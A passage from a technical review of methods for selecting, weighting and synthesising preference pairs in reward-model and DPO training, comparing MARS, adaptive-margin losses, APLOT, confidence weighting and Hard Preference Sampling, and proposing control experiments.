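A hard picture of this kind usually still has a clear label. A dog photographed from an odd angle may confuse a classifier, but people see at once that it is a dog. Such a picture resembles the shadow pair more than a close pair, so good results with hard pictures don't carry over to preference pairs that people disagree about.

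### The missing controls

Three further experiments would show whether closeness contributes to the results in *MARS*. Two of them need no new annotation. They would also need little compute, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran all their experiments on Google Colab machines with A100 GPUs. Every method would need the same number of training pairs and updates, and several random seeds.

**Repeating the low-margin human pairs.** Researchers could add exact copies of the low-margin pairs instead of paraphrases. If this worked as well as *MARS*, the gain would come from extra training on hard pairs already in the human data. That would count against Assumption 1, that the hard pairs are in the synthetic data. If *MARS* did better, the new wording would have helped, but it might have done so by adding variety rather than difficulty.

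One experiment would use the same budget to paraphrase only the high-margin pairs. The theory predicts that these paraphrases would help much less than paraphrases of low-margin pairs. If they helped just as much, closeness would not explain the benefit, and it would hardly matter in practice whether Assumption 1 was true. If they helped less, low-margin pairs would be the better seeds. Researchers should test pairs with strongly negative margins separately, because the high-margin group would otherwise mix pairs that the model ranks well with pairs that it badly misranks.

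A stricter version of this test would shuffle the budget. Researchers would run *MARS* as usual, record how many paraphrases each pair received, and then reassign those counts to pairs at random. This would remove the link with margins but keep the number of new pairs and the unevenness of the budget the same, so any advantage *MARS* had over the shuffled version would have to come from that link. The test should use a larger τ as well as 0.1, because at 0.1 the counts vary so little between pairs that shuffling them would change little.

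Researchers could have people label the paraphrased pairs without seeing the copied labels, then train one reward model on the new labels and another on the copied ones. If the new labels produced a better model, close pairs would be useful mainly when people label them, as the information argument predicts. If both models did equally well, copied labels would be good enough for this purpose, perhaps because the paraphrases mostly teach the model to ignore wording.

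Of these controls, only fresh labels also test whether people find synthetic pairs harder to choose between. Two new annotators would judge each paraphrased pair, and two would judge its human-labelled seed. If annotators disagreed equally often about both, paraphrasing would not have made the choice harder for people, even if the reward model gave the paraphrased pairs smaller margins. If they disagreed more often about the paraphrased pairs, that would give some support to the intuition behind Assumption 1.

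If annotators disagree on 37% of the seeds, as Anthropic's figure suggests, researchers would need about 1,500 pairs of each kind, or 6,000 judgements in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 42%. Comparing each paraphrase with its own seed could reduce that number, because some of the variation between prompts would cancel out.

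## Experiments that remove or down-weight close pairs

*MARS* adds more versions of low-margin pairs, but other methods down-weight or remove them. Most experiments on these methods use DPO, which treats β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the reward for response y to prompt x, where π is the language model in training, π_ref is its starting version and β is a constant. The pair's implicit margin, Δ, is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's reward, and DPO minimises the usual loss, −log σ(Δ).

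A result from DPO may not hold for a reward model. A reward model only has to score the better response higher, whereas DPO changes how likely the language model is to write each response. A pair can be easy to judge even if the language model could not write the better response itself. Researchers also tend to evaluate DPO by the quality of new responses instead of pairwise accuracy, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

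### Reward-model losses that ask for a wider gap

Adaptive-margin losses subtract an offset m from the score gap before calculating the loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

With an offset m, a pair whose model margin is Δ has a gradient weight of σ(m − Δ). At a margin of 0, an offset of 1 raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.73, and a negative offset lowers it. Meta used this loss for Llama 2, with larger offsets for stronger preference grades, which shifts influence from close pairs to clear ones.

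If a pair has many labels, the best-fitting margin can be calculated from the share of people who prefer each response.

| Latent margin | Best-fitting margin, no offset | Best-fitting margin, offset of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.96 |

The offset widens the reward gap by nearly its full amount when the preference is clear, but leaves the gap at zero when preferences are evenly split. When each pair has one label, as in HH-RLHF, the offset pushes the model harder towards whichever response the annotator chose, so the size of the offset on close pairs matters.

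Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, get the offset by asking which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might decide, for example, that A beats B by more than C beats D. The weaker pair's margin then becomes the offset for the stronger pair:

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak), with Δ_weak held fixed

If training could change Δ_weak through this loss, the model could lower the loss by ranking the weaker pair wrongly. The paper gives this formula for reward models but tests only a DPO version.

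Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the offset from the reward model's own ability to write text. Their act-adaptive margin is

m = L(rejected) − L(chosen)

where L is the language-modelling loss, which is high for text that the model would be unlikely to write. The offset is therefore large when the model finds the chosen response much more natural than the rejected one. They also add a small amount of ordinary language-model training, so that the model keeps its ability to write.

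This rule can reduce the weight of the pairs the model could learn the most from. In the shadow pair from the Moon example, the model might be more likely to write the polished wrong answer than the correct one, which would make m negative. With m = −1, the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.73 to 0.50. The published formula also sums the loss over all tokens, so a long rejected response can produce a large offset through length alone. Averaging over tokens would prevent this.

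### APLOT and the weight on hard pairs

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, want the opposite pattern, with larger offsets for pairs that the model finds hard to separate. They compare each chosen response i in a training batch with every rejected response j, including those written for other prompts:

C_ij = γS_ij + (1 − γ)(1 − σ(Δ_ij))

m_i = Σ_j T_ij C_ij

S_ij is how similar the two texts are in meaning, Δ_ij is the difference between their scores, and γ, which worked best at about 0.5, balances the two terms. The weights T_ij come from optimal transport, a method that matches two sets of items so that the total C_ij is as low as possible.

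The method favours low-cost matches, so it tends to give little weight to the most important comparison, between a chosen response and the rejected response from the same pair. Responses to the same prompt usually resemble each other, which makes this match high-cost. Suppose every pair has a score difference of zero, and similarity is 0.9 within a pair and 0.4 between responses to different prompts. The costs are then 0.70 and 0.45, and at the published setting the pair's own rejected response gets only about 8% as much weight as each of the others. The offset therefore depends very little on how hard that pair is.

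The comparisons across prompts have another problem, because Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

The table compares both methods with the ordinary loss. The act-adaptive results include the additional language-model training.

| Method and starting model | Test | Ordinary loss | With the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-adaptive, Qwen2.5-7B | Role-play, knowledge of the character | 56.5% | 68.6% |
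| Act-adaptive, Qwen2.5-7B | Role-play, attractiveness of the character | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| Act-adaptive, Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 87.4% | 90.5% |
| Act-adaptive, Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs | 66.8% | 68.1% |
| APLOT, Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| APLOT, Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 91.8% | 92.1% |

Gains were largest where the ordinary loss performed poorly. For the role-play tests, Fang and colleagues had fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs for each quality, and the model trained with the ordinary loss scored close to chance on characters absent from its training data. Even without the language-model training, the act-adaptive margin raised accuracy by 8.5 points for knowledge and 6.4 for attractiveness. For the general tests, they used an 80,000-pair dataset. More than half of the gain on RewardBench came from its reasoning section, while accuracy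 on the maths part of JudgeBench fell from 85.7% to 75.0%.

Fang and colleagues also change uncertain pairs. They add the reward model's score gap to the act-adaptive margin and put pairs with a high total straight into the training set. In pairs with a low total, they rewrite the rejected response to make it worse, for example by removing a character's gestures and tone. The rewriting turns close pairs into clear synthetic ones, but it added only 0.8 points for knowledge and 1.8 for attractiveness. In a separate test starting from 4,800 pairs, average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds and was back at 61.3% after four.

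APLOT's ten-point gain with Gemma is difficult to attribute to better handling of hard pairs, because most of it came from the safety section, where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 80.8%. On the subtle pairs in Chat Hard, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 42.5%, still worse than guessing. Li and colleagues also took the baseline figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. With the larger model, both the overall gain and the gain on Chat Hard were under half a point.

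### Training DPO on stronger and weaker preferences

Chittepu and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback, where differences between GPT-4's scores indicate which preference is stronger. They built two sets of comparisons between preference pairs, each with twice as many comparisons as pairs. In the first set, every pair was the stronger one equally often. In the second, they compared pairs at random.

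Random comparison gives close pairs less weight without using a rule to remove them, because the model trains only on the stronger pair in each comparison. On average, a pair at the 90th percentile of strength is the stronger one in 3.6 comparisons, and a pair at the 10th percentile is the stronger one in 0.4.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over six random seeds. UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, scored the answers against those from ordinary DPO.

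| Training method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
| Offset equal to the score difference | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by the score difference | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Comparisons, every pair equally often | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| Comparisons at random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |

Weighting every pair equally produced by far the best accuracy on UltraFeedback, but random comparison produced better answers. Chittepu and colleagues found that equal weighting ranked more weak pairs correctly but fewer strong ones, and suggest that it overfits noisy weak preferences.

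They support this with a theoretical bound on the share of new pairs that a model misranks. The bound grows with √(Σ 1/mᵢ²), where mᵢ is the margin for pair i, so a pair with a margin of 0.1 adds 100 times as much to the sum as a pair with a margin of 1. However, the bound applies to new pairs from the same distribution as the training data. On such pairs, the version with more weak preferences was nearly nine points more accurate, so the bound doesn't explain the results.

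The advantage over known score differences is also small, with win rates of 62.4% and 61.3% and margins of error of about 1.1 points each. Chittepu and colleagues report a much larger advantage of 17 points with only 7,500 preference pairs, but that result uses four or more comparisons per pair. With one comparison per pair, which matches the amount of training in the baseline, random comparison won 57% of the time and the known score differences won 60%. The researchers trained the baselines for longer on the full dataset to check whether extra training explained the gains, but they report no such check for the small dataset.

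### Weighting by a weak model's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, reduce the weight of close pairs more directly. They train a small reward model on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and use it to relabel the other 70%. A larger language model then trains on the relabelled pairs with DPO, and each pair's loss is multiplied by

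w = 2σ(|Δ|) − 1

where Δ is the small model's margin. The weight is directly related to the curvature factor c(Δ) from the *MARS* derivation, because c(Δ) = (1 − w²)/4. The two rules therefore rank pairs in exactly opposite orders.

| Small model's margin | Confidence weight w | Curvature factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.045 |

Afzali and colleagues also tried keeping only the 30% of relabelled pairs with the widest margins, about 21% of the original dataset. The table gives the share of prompts on which an outside reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting version's.

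| Model and part of HH-RLHF | All pairs, human labels | Most confident 30% | Confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmless | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, helpful | 70.2% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 71.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | 65.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpful | 58.5% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 72.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

Afzali and colleagues conclude that a confident subset works better than the full set of human labels. These figures clearly support that only for the harmless part. On the combined data, filtering did worse than human labels for both models. Weighting did better than filtering in all six cases, which suggests that the less confident pairs were still useful.

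The comparison with human labels is flawed because models trained on different labels are scored against different baselines. Before DPO, each language model is trained to imitate the chosen responses in its own data, and after DPO it is scored against that starting version. A model trained on human labels could score lower because its starting version was better, even if its final answers were just as good.

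An earlier method labels pairs with a small model that matched human labels on combined HH-RLHF only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Across four sizes of OPT model, DPO averaged 61.2% when trained on the small model's labels and 59.9% when trained on human labels. If nearly random labels do as well as human ones on this measure, a gain of a few points is weak evidence of better labels.

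A comparison of weighting formulas avoids much of this problem because the small model supplies the labels for every formula. With Qwen, the weight w gave an average score of 72.7%, while σ(|Δ|), which never falls below 0.5, gave 69.4%. This supports giving close pairs very little weight. But a third formula, min(|Δ|, 1), also gives evenly matched pairs no weight and reached only 68.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

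### Pairs with a high validation loss

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that difficult examples harm DPO-style training. The researchers identified these examples by their validation loss, a model's loss on pairs held out of its training. In experiments with four starting models on UltraFeedback, training on difficult examples lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

These pairs aren't necessarily close. If the validation loss is −log σ(Δ), the pairs with the highest losses are those the model confidently ranks in the opposite order to their labels, and *MARS* doesn't favour those pairs either.

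### Hard Preference Sampling

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, argue for training on the most difficult rejected responses. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, starts with many responses to each prompt, scored by a reward model. The best one becomes the chosen response, and the method draws a rejected response y from the others with probability proportional to

e^(γ r(x, y))

A large γ favours responses that score nearly as high as the best. At γ = 5, a response that scores one point higher than another is about 150 times as likely to be drawn.

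The theory assumes γ is above 1, and the researchers prove that as γ grows without limit, training focuses on the gap between the best response and its closest rival. But in the experiments, they raised γ from −5 to 5 in stages. A negative γ favours the worst responses, so training began with very clear pairs and moved on to close ones later.

Zou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on prompts from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 100 additional responses to each prompt. Their ordinary DPO baseline paired the best response with the worst, as West-of-N does.

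| Measure | DPO on best and worst | DPO with Hard Preference Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin, HH-RLHF | 0.35 | 2.72 |
| Implicit margin, PKU-SafeRLHF | −5.44 | −5.36 |
| Outside reward model's score, HH-RLHF | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Outside reward model's score, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| Human rating out of 5 | 3.82 | 3.93 |

Hard Preference Sampling won 58.7% of direct comparisons on HH-RLHF, lost 13.6% and tied the rest, as judged by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is hard to reconcile with the outside reward model's scores, which were almost identical. The human ratings also favour Hard Preference Sampling, but the difference is small and comes from 30 prompts.

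Zou and colleagues take wider implicit margins as a sign that the model will produce fewer harmful answers. But, as the outside scores suggest, a wider margin on a fixed pair doesn't show that the model writes better new answers. The large increase on HH-RLHF occurred only with DPO. With four other training losses, the margin rose by 0.01 to 0.88.

Part of the increase may come from an offset in the loss. In one published form, the loss for a single sampled rejected response is −log σ(Δ − log N), where N is the number of rejected responses. When N is about 100, the offset is about 4.6, which would widen margins regardless of how the method chose its pairs. In the form given for practical use, the weights cancel N if all the responses are included, so the size of any offset depends on how the code handles sampling.

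### Clear to a judge but not yet learned

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* combines the two approaches in a measure called alignment potential. It is high when a separate reward model gives a pair a wide margin (the explicit margin) but the language model in training does not yet do so. Leaving aside the difference in scale,

alignment potential = explicit margin − current implicit margin

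If the explicit margins matched the latent ones, and the language model's implicit margins equalled the model margins in the Moon example, the shadow pair would have a potential of 4, the eclipse pair 0 and the lamp pair −2. A developer would train on the shadow pair first. Very clear pairs can lose their value under this measure because they have little potential left once the model ranks them by a wide margin.

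The method relies heavily on the judge. The mislabelled pair described earlier, with an implicit margin of −5.5, has a potential above 5.5, so the method would select it ahead of the shadow pair.

This suggests that the experiments conflict because pairs help when a good judge finds them clear and the model hasn't learned them yet, while pairs that every judge finds close mostly add noise. The confidence-weighting results partly support this explanation, because performance usually improved when close pairs counted for less. They don't test whether unlearned pairs are more useful, since the weights depend on the small model's margins and not on what the larger model has already learned. The UltraFeedback experiment also fits the explanation, because random comparison led to better answers.

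The accuracy results from that experiment don't fit as well. Training on weak pairs helped a model predict the labels of other weak pairs, which couldn't happen if those labels were mostly noise. This is possibly because GPT-4 supplied the scores. A small difference in its scores may reflect a consistent tendency that a model can learn, even if people would be evenly split. Chittepu and colleagues also reversed up to half of the strength comparisons at random, and the equally weighted version's accuracy rose slightly. With half reversed, the comparisons no longer indicate which preference is stronger, so most of the gain in accuracy must have another cause.

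Examples with a high validation loss are harmful, which seems to contradict the explanation, because many of them should be clear pairs that the model hasn't learned. The explanation can still hold if many of the labels are wrong, or if the better responses are too far beyond what the model can write. The second reason would apply to DPO but not necessarily to a reward model. Having careful human judges relabel the difficult pairs would show how much of the harm comes from wrong labels.

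Hard Preference Sampling also fits poorly with the idea that close pairs harm training. If the quality of 100 responses is normally distributed, the best is about 5.0 standard deviations above the worst but only 0.4 above the second best. Almost any judge should therefore find the pairs in the last stage close, yet the trained model did at least as well on most measures as one trained on the best and worst responses. The early training on clear pairs may have prevented the harm. An experiment that kept γ at 5 throughout would test this.

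APLOT's results with wrong labels are also unexpected. When Li and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in a set of 20,000 training pairs, average accuracy on three tests was 76.2% with APLOT and 72.4% with the ordinary loss. Wrongly labelled pairs tend to have low margins, so a method that puts more weight on hard pairs should have made the damage worse. A fixed offset of 1 for every pair also raised accuracy, to 74.0%, so at least part of the benefit didn't require identifying hard pairs.
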